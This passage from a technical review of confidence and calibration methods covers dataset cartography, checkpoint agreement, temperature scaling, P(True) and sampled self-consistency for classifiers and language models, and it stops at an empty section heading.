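Better calibration may sometimes bring better coherence. When Matta and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to think step by step, its RMSCE fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its deviation from the conjunction rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144. Only its sensitivity to rewording stayed almost the same, moving from 0.498 to 0.488. These results do not fully match the claim in the paper's abstract that common interventions that reduce RMSCE leave the structural violations unchanged.

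## Confidence measured over training epochs

As a classifier trains, its predictions settle in the first epoch for some examples and keep changing until the end for others. Researchers first used this history to find bad labels in datasets, and later to judge whether a prediction for a new input is right. A new input has no gold label, so the later methods needed statistics that don't depend on one.

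### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta and colleagues start from *p*ₑ, the probability that the model gives an example's gold label at the end of epoch *e*. After *E* epochs they compute three statistics for each training example:

- Confidence (the gold-label confidence): μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ
- Variability: σ = √((1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²)
- Correctness: the share of epochs at which the gold label is the model's top label

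The wolf photograph in the earlier example had gold-label probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 over five epochs. Its confidence is 0.60, its variability is 0.21 and its correctness is 0.8. Correctness is the coarsest of the three measures because it can take only six values over five epochs.

A data map plots every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Most examples lie at the top left, with high confidence and low variability, and are easy to learn. Examples at the bottom left, where both are low, are hard to learn because the model rarely predicts their gold label during training. Examples on the right are ambiguous because the probability of their gold label rises and falls across epochs.

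The points form a bell-shaped curve, partly because the mean limits the standard deviation. Numbers between 0 and 1 with mean μ cannot have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)). Variability can therefore be at most 0.22 when confidence is 0.95, but up to 0.5 when confidence is 0.5.

Swayamdipta and colleagues built their maps with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, which they trained as a classifier for five or six epochs on each of four datasets. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In WinoGrande it predicts which word fills a gap, and in QNLI it predicts whether a sentence answers a question. An example's position on the map is fairly stable when the random starting point changes. On WinoGrande, the values from five runs had an average correlation of at least 0.75. But the same example can fall in a different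 region with a different kind of model.

They then trained new models on a third of each dataset, chosen by region. Each cell below shows the percentage accuracy on questions like those in the training set, then on a test set from another source.

| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| A random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
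| The hard-to-learn third | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| The most ambiguous third | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

For all four datasets, training on the ambiguous third gave better results on the outside test than training on the whole dataset (SNLI and MultiNLI share one outside test). Some of the gains are small. WinoGrande's was 1.6 percentage points, or about seven of the 424 questions in its outside test. Training on the third of WinoGrande with the highest confidence gave worse results on both tests (69.4 and 83.9) than training on a random third.

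Easy examples were still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17 per cent of WinoGrande, it performed at chance level. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough for the model to learn.

### Low confidence in a label the model rejects

A model can assign low confidence to the gold label and high confidence to another when the gold label is wrong. In one SNLI example, the first sentence describes pedestrians walking down a street past the Temple Bar, and the second states that the pedestrians are outside. The dataset labels the pair a contradiction, although the first sentence plainly entails the second.

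Suppose an example is mislabeled as contradiction when the correct answer is entailment, and at every epoch a model gives entailment 0.97, neutral 0.01 and contradiction 0.02 (invented figures). The gold-label confidence is 0.02 and the variability is 0, which puts the example in the hard-to-learn region even though the model is nearly certain of the correct answer. Correcting the label would raise the confidence to 0.97 without any change in the model.

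A low value doesn't prove that the model is sure of another label either. With three classes, the model might give the gold label 0.02 and each of the other two 0.49. You need the full set of probabilities to tell whether the model favors one wrong label or is split between several.

Confidence falls when the model and the annotator disagree, so it is useful for finding annotation errors. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1 per cent of the WinoGrande training examples and trained again. The flipped examples moved towards lower confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one using only variability reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70 per cent. The test was easy because they had flipped only easy-to-learn examples, whose original labels the model had firmly learned.

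On the original labels, the same kind of classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 in SNLI. Two members of the team relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, they judged 76 per cent of the flagged examples and 4 per cent of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or ambiguous. In WinoGrande, the shares were 67 and 13 per cent. The paper describes a sample of 50 flagged examples from each dataset, which cannot be right for WinoGrande if the classifier flagged only 31. A flag is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but up to a third of the flagged labels were sound.

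Low confidence can also reflect human disagreement about the answer. In the part of SNLI that has several human labels per example, annotators usually agreed on examples with high gold-label confidence and often disagreed on those with low confidence. Variability added little information about human agreement once confidence was known.

### Wrong labels that the model learns

A network trained for long enough can memorize wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after replacing between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels with random wrong digits. After five epochs, the network still predicted the true digit for 83 to 96 per cent of the mislabelled images, depending on the share of wrong labels. After 200 epochs, it predicted the wrong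 training label for 96 to 98 per cent of them.

An average over many epochs therefore mixes epochs from before and after the model has learned the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes measured the effect with the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. With 80 per cent of labels wrong, the average loss over the first 10 epochs separated mislabelled from correctly labelled images with an AUROC of 0.977, but the average over the first 50 epochs reached only 0.722. With 20 per cent wrong, the AUROC stayed above 0.99 for both averages.

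In the most extreme runs, every training label was wrong. The network still learned to predict 96 per cent of those labels, so in the late epochs most examples would look easy to learn on a data map. Its accuracy on new images was 0.5 per cent.

### From training examples to new inputs

Nobody can compute gold-label confidence for a new question, because its gold label is unknown. But if training history shows which kinds of examples are hard for a model, the model might learn to be less confident about new questions of the same kind.

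The idea of measuring confidence over training epochs goes back to forgetting events, which Toneva and colleagues introduced in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2019). A forgetting event occurs when a model misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly in the previous epoch. If the predictions over five epochs are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, the example has two forgetting events. Examples with many forgetting events tend to be harder to classify.

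*Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler measure than forgetting events, the share *c* of epochs at which the model classifies a training example correctly. This is the same quantity as correctness in dataset cartography, except that Moon and colleagues record it for each batch during training. An example that the model gets wrong for three epochs and then right for two has no forgetting events but a *c* of only 0.4.

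Moon and colleagues assume that *c* is roughly proportional to the chance that the model gets an example right. They acknowledge that it is not a proper estimate of a probability, because successive epochs are not independent trials. They therefore use it mainly to rank examples. Let κ be the model's ordinary confidence, such as the probability of its top label. For two examples *i* and *j* with cᵢ > cⱼ, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

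penalty = max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ))

Suppose the model was right about one example at 90 per cent of the epochs and about another at 50 per cent, and now gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.80. The order is correct, but the confidences differ by 0.15 and the proportions of correct epochs differ by 0.40, so the penalty is 0.25. Lowering the second confidence to 0.55 would remove it. Pairs with equal proportions have no penalty. To save computation, the method compares each example in a batch only with the next one.

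After training, the method needs no labels or saved checkpoints. The model makes one prediction, and the top probability is its confidence. Moon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with three kinds of image classifier and five runs of each. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 76.8 per cent and the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.072 to 0.062, so confidence identified wrong predictions better.

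The competing methods averaged 50 randomised predictions or several saved snapshots of the network. The ranking penalty still gave the smallest area in six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, according to the published results, although Moon and colleagues count seven. Some of the margins are within the variation between runs.

Better ranking did not always bring good calibration. On CIFAR-100, the penalty gave the best risk-coverage result for a VGG-16 network but left it poorly calibrated. The penalty lowered the ECE from 0.198 to 0.139, while averaging randomised predictions lowered it to 0.034.

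### Agreement between epochs

Another approach is to save checkpoints during training, use each one to label the new input, and count how often each label occurs. This doesn't require knowing the correct label. The labels vary because the model's weights change during training, unlike the variation among repeated answers from one finished model.

Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), in *United We Stand*, do this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. For an input *x* and a class *c*, the agreement score is the share of all predictions, over *N* networks and *E* epochs, that name that class:

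Agr(x, c) = (number of predictions of c) / (N × E)

The final answer, called the maximum-agreement prediction, is the class with the highest agreement score. Suppose three networks each label a photograph of a wolf at ten epochs, which gives 30 predictions: 17 for "wolf", 9 for "husky" and 4 for "fox". The agreement scores are 0.57 for "wolf" and 0.30 for "husky", so the maximum-agreement prediction is "wolf". If two networks choose "husky" and one chooses "fox" at the last epoch, an ordinary majority vote at that epoch would return "husky".

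The method relies on the fact that networks that classify an image correctly must all choose the same label, while networks that get it wrong can choose different ones. Stern and colleagues also prove, for linear regression models under simplifying assumptions, that if all the models start to overfit at once, they disagree more. A step that lowers a model's training error but raises its test error also moves its predictions away from those of the other models. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, for which Stern and colleagues checked the pattern by experiment.

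They put wrong labels into the training data to cause heavy overfitting, and kept the test data clean. They trained five networks on each dataset, for 200 epochs on most image datasets. The table below shows the accuracy in per cent. Two of the datasets in it already contained labelling errors.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | One network | Majority vote at the last epoch | Maximum agreement |
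|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.4 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 43.5 | 54.0 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 51.1 | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| QNLI, 40% | 74.5 | 74.6 | 82.5 |
| Clothing1M, about 38% (existing errors) | 65.1 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Animal10N, about 8% (existing errors) | 86.0 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

The gains are largest when the networks have learned many wrong labels late in training, because the predictions from earlier epochs then outweigh those from later ones. Using a few checkpoints equally spaced over training worked almost as well as using all of them.

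These figures show that the label with the most agreement is often right, but not that the agreement score itself predicts correctness. To test that, Stern and colleagues took the score of the ensemble's final prediction and subtracted the highest score among the other labels. In the wolf example, the difference is 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. Most final predictions with a negative difference were wrong, and the vast majority of correct predictions had a positive one. The difference therefore helps predict correctness, but they did not test whether an agreement of, say, 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being right.

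Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, uses the checkpoints of a single network, which avoids the cost of training several. The method compares the prediction of each checkpoint with that of the finished model and declines to answer if they disagree too much. Late disagreements are more worrying than early ones, because nearly every network makes mistakes at the start. A weight of the form (t/T)ᵏ takes account of this, where *t* is the number of the checkpoint and *T* is the total:

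disagreement = Σₜ (t/T)ᵏ × aₜ

Here aₜ is 1 if checkpoint *t* disagrees with the final prediction and 0 otherwise. With ten checkpoints and *k* = 2, disagreements at the first three checkpoints add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, while a single disagreement at the ninth adds 0.81. Setting *k* to 0 counts all disagreements equally.

Rabanser reports that checkpoint disagreement achieved state-of-the-art results in deciding when to abstain, and applied the method to classification, regression and time series. It also remained effective when training included differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the data, whereas many other methods got worse. A single run is limited because its late checkpoints are all close to one solution. An ensemble partly avoids this because its networks are trained separately and may end at different solutions.

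### Counting changes across the whole training set

Researchers can track a model's predictions across a whole training set to see when it begins to learn wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tried this with statistical complexity, which is highest for predictions between complete uncertainty and complete certainty. They multiply the prediction's entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the prediction's scaled squared distance from equal probabilities. The product is zero when all classes have the same probability or when one class has all of it. With ten classes, it is highest when the top label has a probability of about 0.76.

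Over 40 runs on MNIST, the average complexity peaked later as the share of wrong labels rose (a rank correlation of 0.93), while the best accuracy on new images came slightly earlier (−0.67). The values are averages over ten runs at each rate:

| Wrong labels | Epoch of peak complexity | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch at which the network has learned half the wrong labels | Accuracy lost by stopping at the peak (points) |
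|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 4.9 | 20.1 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 4.1 | 20.9 | 31.0 |
| 80% | 31.8 | 3.1 | 23.2 | 60.0 |

The peak is in complexity, not confidence. At the two higher rates, mean confidence was only about 0.6 when complexity peaked. The network was already learning the wrong labels by then, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rising confidence from the effect of memorization.

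Even low confidence can be misleading here. With 40 per cent of training labels wrong, the network's mean confidence at the peak was also about 0.6, but at its best epoch, around the same time, it classified 96.5 per cent of new images correctly. When only 60 per cent of training labels are right, 0.6 is a good estimate of the chance that the top label matches the *recorded* label, but greatly understates the chance that the top label matches the true digit.

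Counting changed predictions was a better guide to when to stop training. The Label Wave rule tracks the share of training examples whose top label changes from one epoch to the next, and stops training when that share reaches its first minimum. Its best version lost 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy at the four rates. Counting changes over the first 50 epochs also helped identify mislabelled images without using their recorded labels. The count separated them from correctly labelled images with an AUROC of 0.928 when 20 per cent of labels were wrong, but only 0.659 when 80 per cent were.

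### Errors that the model makes early and keeps

All these methods treat a steady prediction as a sign that the answer is correct, so they fail when the model is steadily wrong. For example, a classifier may learn in the first epoch to label any dog-like animal in snow as a husky. Every checkpoint would then label a new photograph of a wolf in snow "husky". The epoch-wise agreement would be 1 and the checkpoint disagreement 0, but the answer would be wrong. Adding more networks won't help if they all learn the same shortcut from the same data.

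Baygorrea and Gomes observed an error of this kind after a single epoch. In some runs, they replaced 40 per cent of the labels with the next digit, so that a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. After one epoch, the network predicted the next digit for 21 per cent of the mislabelled images. This is close to the figure of about 19 per cent expected if it made no difference which images had wrong labels, so the network had learned to confuse each digit with the next rather than memorized particular images. With this kind of mislabelling, the peak in complexity was also no longer linked to the share of wrong labels, and it typically came in the first epoch at every rate.

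Stern and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave all the mislabelled examples in each class the same wrong label. With 40 per cent of labels wrong this way, the accuracy of the maximum-agreement prediction declined late in training, which it rarely did elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, the prediction was 4.1 points more accurate than the majority vote at the last epoch, compared with 8.5 points when the same share of labels was wrong at random. But on CIFAR-10 it was 21.6 points more accurate, so the method can still work when labelling errors are systematic.

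Networks also share more mistakes on harder tasks. A majority of the five networks agreed on the same wrong label more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On Animal10N, which contains animals that human annotators confuse, the maximum-agreement prediction reached 87.4 per cent, slightly less than the 87.9 per cent from averaging the networks' probabilities.

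## The probability a model gives its answer

A trained classifier computes a probability for every prediction, so a user can get a confidence score without saved checkpoints or extra networks. The usual score is the largest softmax output, the probability of the class the model picks. A language model also computes a probability for each token it writes, but it is harder to combine these into one number for a whole answer and to know what that number is the probability of.

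### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

By the mid-2010s, image classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a small network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 photographs. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

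The training loss partly explains this. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of their correct labels closer to 1. Late in one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent, but the loss on those images rose because the network had become worse at estimating its chance of being right.

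The remedy that worked best on images was temperature scaling, which applies the temperature *T* known from sampling to a classifier's logits *z*:

confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top probability is 0.94. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability is 0.74. The first class still has the largest logit, so the prediction does not change. Guo and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE from 0.1653 to 0.0126. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, so a single number was enough to correct most of the overconfidence.

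Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Platt scaling takes the raw score *z* of a two-class model and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled data:

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Platt scaling with *a* set to 1/*T* and *b* set to 0 is temperature scaling for two classes. If *a* is positive, a higher score always gives a higher confidence, so Platt scaling can improve calibration but cannot change the AUROC.

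With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, even though it never changes a prediction. A second input with logits 4, 1.5 and −6 has a top probability of 0.92 at a temperature of 1, slightly below the first input's 0.94. At a temperature of 2, its top probability is 0.77, above the first input's 0.74. The order changes because the higher temperature gives the third class a probability of 0.10 on the first input but less than 0.01 on the second.

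Large networks are not always overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters in a ResNet. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the improvement, so they concluded that architecture strongly affects calibration.

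### From tokens to a whole answer

A language model computes each token's probability given the question and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

P(answer) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers get low probabilities. An answer of twenty tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, compared with 0.95 for a single token. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 in both cases. Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this mean.

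The geometric mean of the token probabilities can be high even when one important token has a low probability. In the sentence "The Suez Canal opened to shipping in the year 1869", most of the tokens are predictable, and the date is the key fact. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that decides the date has 0.30, the product is 0.25 but the geometric mean is 0.93.

A model's confidence in an answer can be computed from the sum or the average of the answer's token log-probabilities, and neither rule is always better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared them using five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each option's score was either the sum or the average, and a softmax over the scores gave the confidence in the top option. The sum had the higher AUROC in eight of the ten pairings of model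 and dataset. However, the two rules can pick different options, so their AUROCs may not be based on the same answers.

Temperature scaling is also less predictable for whole answers. A temperature changes each token's probability by an amount that depends on the competing tokens, and these changes add up differently for different answers. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) recomputed answer probabilities at temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 5 for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The ranking of the answers changed in all 13 combinations tested. AUROC was better than at temperature 1 in none of the combinations at temperature 0.5, in five at temperature 2, and in four at temperature 5.

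### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2. The most probable string has probability 0.5, but the answer it expresses has probability 0.8. If the figures were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the most probable string would be "Lyon", although the model would name Paris 60 per cent of the time. Researchers call this competition between different wordings of the same answer surface-form competition.

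The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nobody can list all those strings for an open-ended question, so researchers usually sample answers and group them by meaning. Some answers are hard to assign to a group. For example, if someone asks how a coin will land, it is unclear whether "probably heads" should count as "heads".

One solution is to make every answer a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters and measured the probability that models gave each letter. They tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, most of them only pretrained. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Replacing one option with "none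 of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

Competition between wordings probably also explains part of the context effect that Kim and Kang measured. After a bare question, a model may be about to write a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even if the sentence would state the same fact. The token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when they read it after the bare question and 0.757 when they read it after the prompt that produced the answer. Most of the difference came from telling the model to give only a short guess.

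### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also used a self-check that they called P(True). The prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence score is the probability of the option "True". Many later versions divide by the total for the two options:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

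If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The answer's length and wording no longer affect the score directly, because the model is judging an answer it has already written. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) had used a similar score two months earlier, called "indirect logit".

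The original tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, word prediction and code. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated but helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. The examples came from the same test sets as the questions, so a developer would need labelled answers of the same kind to get this benefit. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

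The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Showing a model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them improved its judgment on questions with short answers, but less so on code and mathematics.

Later results vary widely. In Phalod's experiment, P(True) was the best of three scores for some models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but not for any model on TruthfulQA. The table gives AUROCs:

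| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

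TinyLlama's 0.363 on TruthfulQA is worse than guessing, because the model usually gave its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. Phalod suggests that a model that has learned a misconception may both repeat it and judge it to be true, but offers this only as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model also got only about 28 per cent of the ARC questions right, close to guessing among four options, so their poor self-checks on ARC are weak evidence about more capable models.

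A model's family seems to matter as well as its size. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.73 for three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but only 0.49 to 0.55 for Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion. Perplexity, which does not need a second prompt, did better for five of the six models, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.76.

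P(True) gives mixed results on newer commercial models. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.63, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.90 for GPT-4.1's answers on four datasets. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports lower values for three models on questions about tables, from 0.507 for a Gemini model to 0.61. Matta and colleagues also measured a low value, 0.596, on SimpleQA. Because the results vary this much, anyone who wants to use P(True) should first test it on their own model and kind of question.

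### Likely text, good answers and events in the world

*Express Your Doubts*, a position paper by Eitan Wagner and Omri Abend, argues that token probabilities should not be used to estimate the probability that something is true. It distinguishes three distributions that a language model could be meant to match, and illustrates the differences with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

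- A distribution over likely text gives "heads" the share of texts that continue that way. This might be 0.7, say, if people write about heads more often than heads occur.
- A distribution over good responses gives "heads" a probability of 1, because always predicting heads is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that predicted heads in 60 per cent of its replies would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time.
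- The probability of the event is 0.6.

Pretraining teaches a model to match the distribution of text, and post-training moves it towards the distribution of answers that post-training favours. Neither has to match how things are in the world. Text is a biased record of the world because people leave out what is obvious. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

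If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a model will predict "heads" with that same probability only if its estimate is correct and it chooses its predictions at random in proportion to that estimate. Choosing at random conflicts with being right as often as possible, which requires predicting "heads" every time. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend "second-order prediction", in which the model states the probability as part of its answer. This removes the conflict because "60 per cent" is itself the most accurate answer.

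The same reasoning applies to factual questions. In the earlier Suez Canal example, a model that is 60 per cent sure of a date should still give that date every time. On this view, researchers make a "category error" when they find that token probabilities exceed accuracy and call it a calibration failure, because the two numbers were never meant to be equal.

The abstract listed by ICML calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method", but the preprint makes an exception for a separate estimator that developers train to produce probabilities. The preprint also acknowledges that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today, but describes this as a shortcoming that better models could fix.

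### Whether token probabilities still help

The argument explains why token probabilities are often too high, but they can still help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If post-training had fully achieved the second distribution, every answer would have a probability of 1, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The models that Kim and Kang tested had been through post-training, and the token probability, read after the prompt that produced the answer, still had an average AUROC of 0.757. As the argument predicts, the average token probability was higher than the accuracy in all 20 pairings of model and dataset.

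One likely reason is that developers usually limit how far post-training can change a model. When they train with rewards, they commonly penalize the model for departing from its earlier distribution, as Wagner and Abend note. The model then keeps some of its earlier uncertainty, but its probabilities become more extreme. Suppose training multiplies all the logits by 2.5. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 between two options becomes 0.73 to 0.27, and a split of 0.8 to 0.2 becomes 0.97 to 0.03. Both top probabilities are now too high, but the second is still higher than the first.

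Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different sets of questions. They warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

Their results for pretrained models also show when the first and third distributions can be close. In ordinary text, the letter that follows a list of options and the word "Answer" is usually the correct one, so a model that predicts such text well will give each letter a probability close to its chance of being correct. This is consistent with the position paper, which accepts that text probabilities can match event probabilities where the text reports events faithfully. However, most questions do not come with lettered options and an answer key.

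A developer with labelled answers does not need the probability a model gives its answer to equal the chance that the answer is right, because Platt scaling can turn any score into an estimate of that chance. The preprint makes an exception for a separate estimator, and the fitted curve is a simple example of one, though it may stop working when the questions change.

Token probabilities are probably more useful for finding the questions a model is likely to get wrong than for choosing between its attempts at one question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) averaged four measures of token certainty over whole responses, including the reasoning, to competition mathematics problems and difficult science questions. The scores ranked different questions better than they ranked right and wrong answers to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, although the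 difference was statistically clear in only 34. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two rankings have different targets.

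## Agreement among repeated answers

Sampled agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of answers that match when a language model is asked the same question several times. It needs no token probabilities, so it works with commercial services that return only text. The method began as a way to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Wang and colleagues had a model reason through each problem several times and kept the most common answer. Developers now also use the level of agreement as a confidence score, assuming that a model repeats an answer more often when it is right.

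### Sampling and counting

To measure agreement, a program asks the model the question *K* times at a temperature above zero, each time without the earlier answers in view. It groups the answers that match and divides the size of the largest group by *K*:

C = n_maj / K

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the share of 20 samples that match the greedy answer. This share can differ from the majority answer's share. If the greedy answer is 1869 but 12 of the 20 samples are 1859, the majority answer has an agreement of 0.6 and the greedy answer has at most 0.4.

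Small samples give rough estimates. If a model gives an answer 80 per cent of the time, the answer's share will typically be off by about 0.13 in a sample of ten and by about 0.06 in a sample of 50. Even random guessing produces some agreement, because some answer is always the most common. Ten random picks among four options have an average agreement of 0.42, and 50 have about 0.32. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, random guesses rarely match, so an agreement of 0.4 is much stronger evidence that the model isn't guessing at random.

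### Deciding which answers match

A program can compare option letters or whole numbers as strings. Comparing free text this way would split different wordings of one answer into separate groups, just as token probability is split among paraphrases. Researchers often use an entailment model instead, which is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Two answers match if each follows from the other. "Paris" and "It is Paris" pass this test as answers to the same question, but "November 1869" and "1869" may not, because the month does not follow from the year. Researchers can also ask a second language model whether two answers mean the same thing. This judge model can allow for differences like the missing month, but it costs more to run.

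Matching errors change the agreement score. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing but the matcher splits them into groups of five and three, agreement drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A matcher that is too lenient raises agreement by grouping answers that mean different things. Some questions have several right answers, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean any answer is wrong.

### Semantic entropy

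Agreement uses only the size of one group. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure that takes account of all of them, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to detect false statements in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. If group *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The group probabilities can come from the token probabilities of the sampled answers or from each group's share of the samples. Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0. A split of eight and two has an entropy of 0.50 (with natural logarithms), and a split of eight, one and one has 0.64, although agreement is 0.8 for both splits.

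Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, not confidence in one answer, and takes more computation than agreement. Sorting ten answers into groups takes up to 45 comparisons, while comparing each with one main answer takes at most ten. Ni and colleagues prefer agreement for this reason.

*Generating with Confidence* measures how similar each pair of answers is, rather than sorting answers into fixed groups. It uses these similarities to compute a number that works like a count of distinct meanings. If ten answers fall into three groups, fully alike within each group and unrelated across groups, the number is exactly 3. It is the same whether the groups contain eight, one and one answers or four, three and three.

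### Eight votes for a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times. It chooses B eight times, C once and D once, and the right answer is C. The agreement is 0.8, but the majority answer is wrong.

More samples would not help. If the model chooses B with probability 0.8, agreement across a thousand samples will be close to 0.8, and the majority answer will almost certainly still be wrong. Voting makes the result worse, because a single sample has a one-in-ten chance of being right and the majority has almost none. The same problem arises when developers use majority answers as training labels. Agreement can serve as a confidence score only if few of the questions with high agreement are like this one.

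### An audit with 265,000 samples

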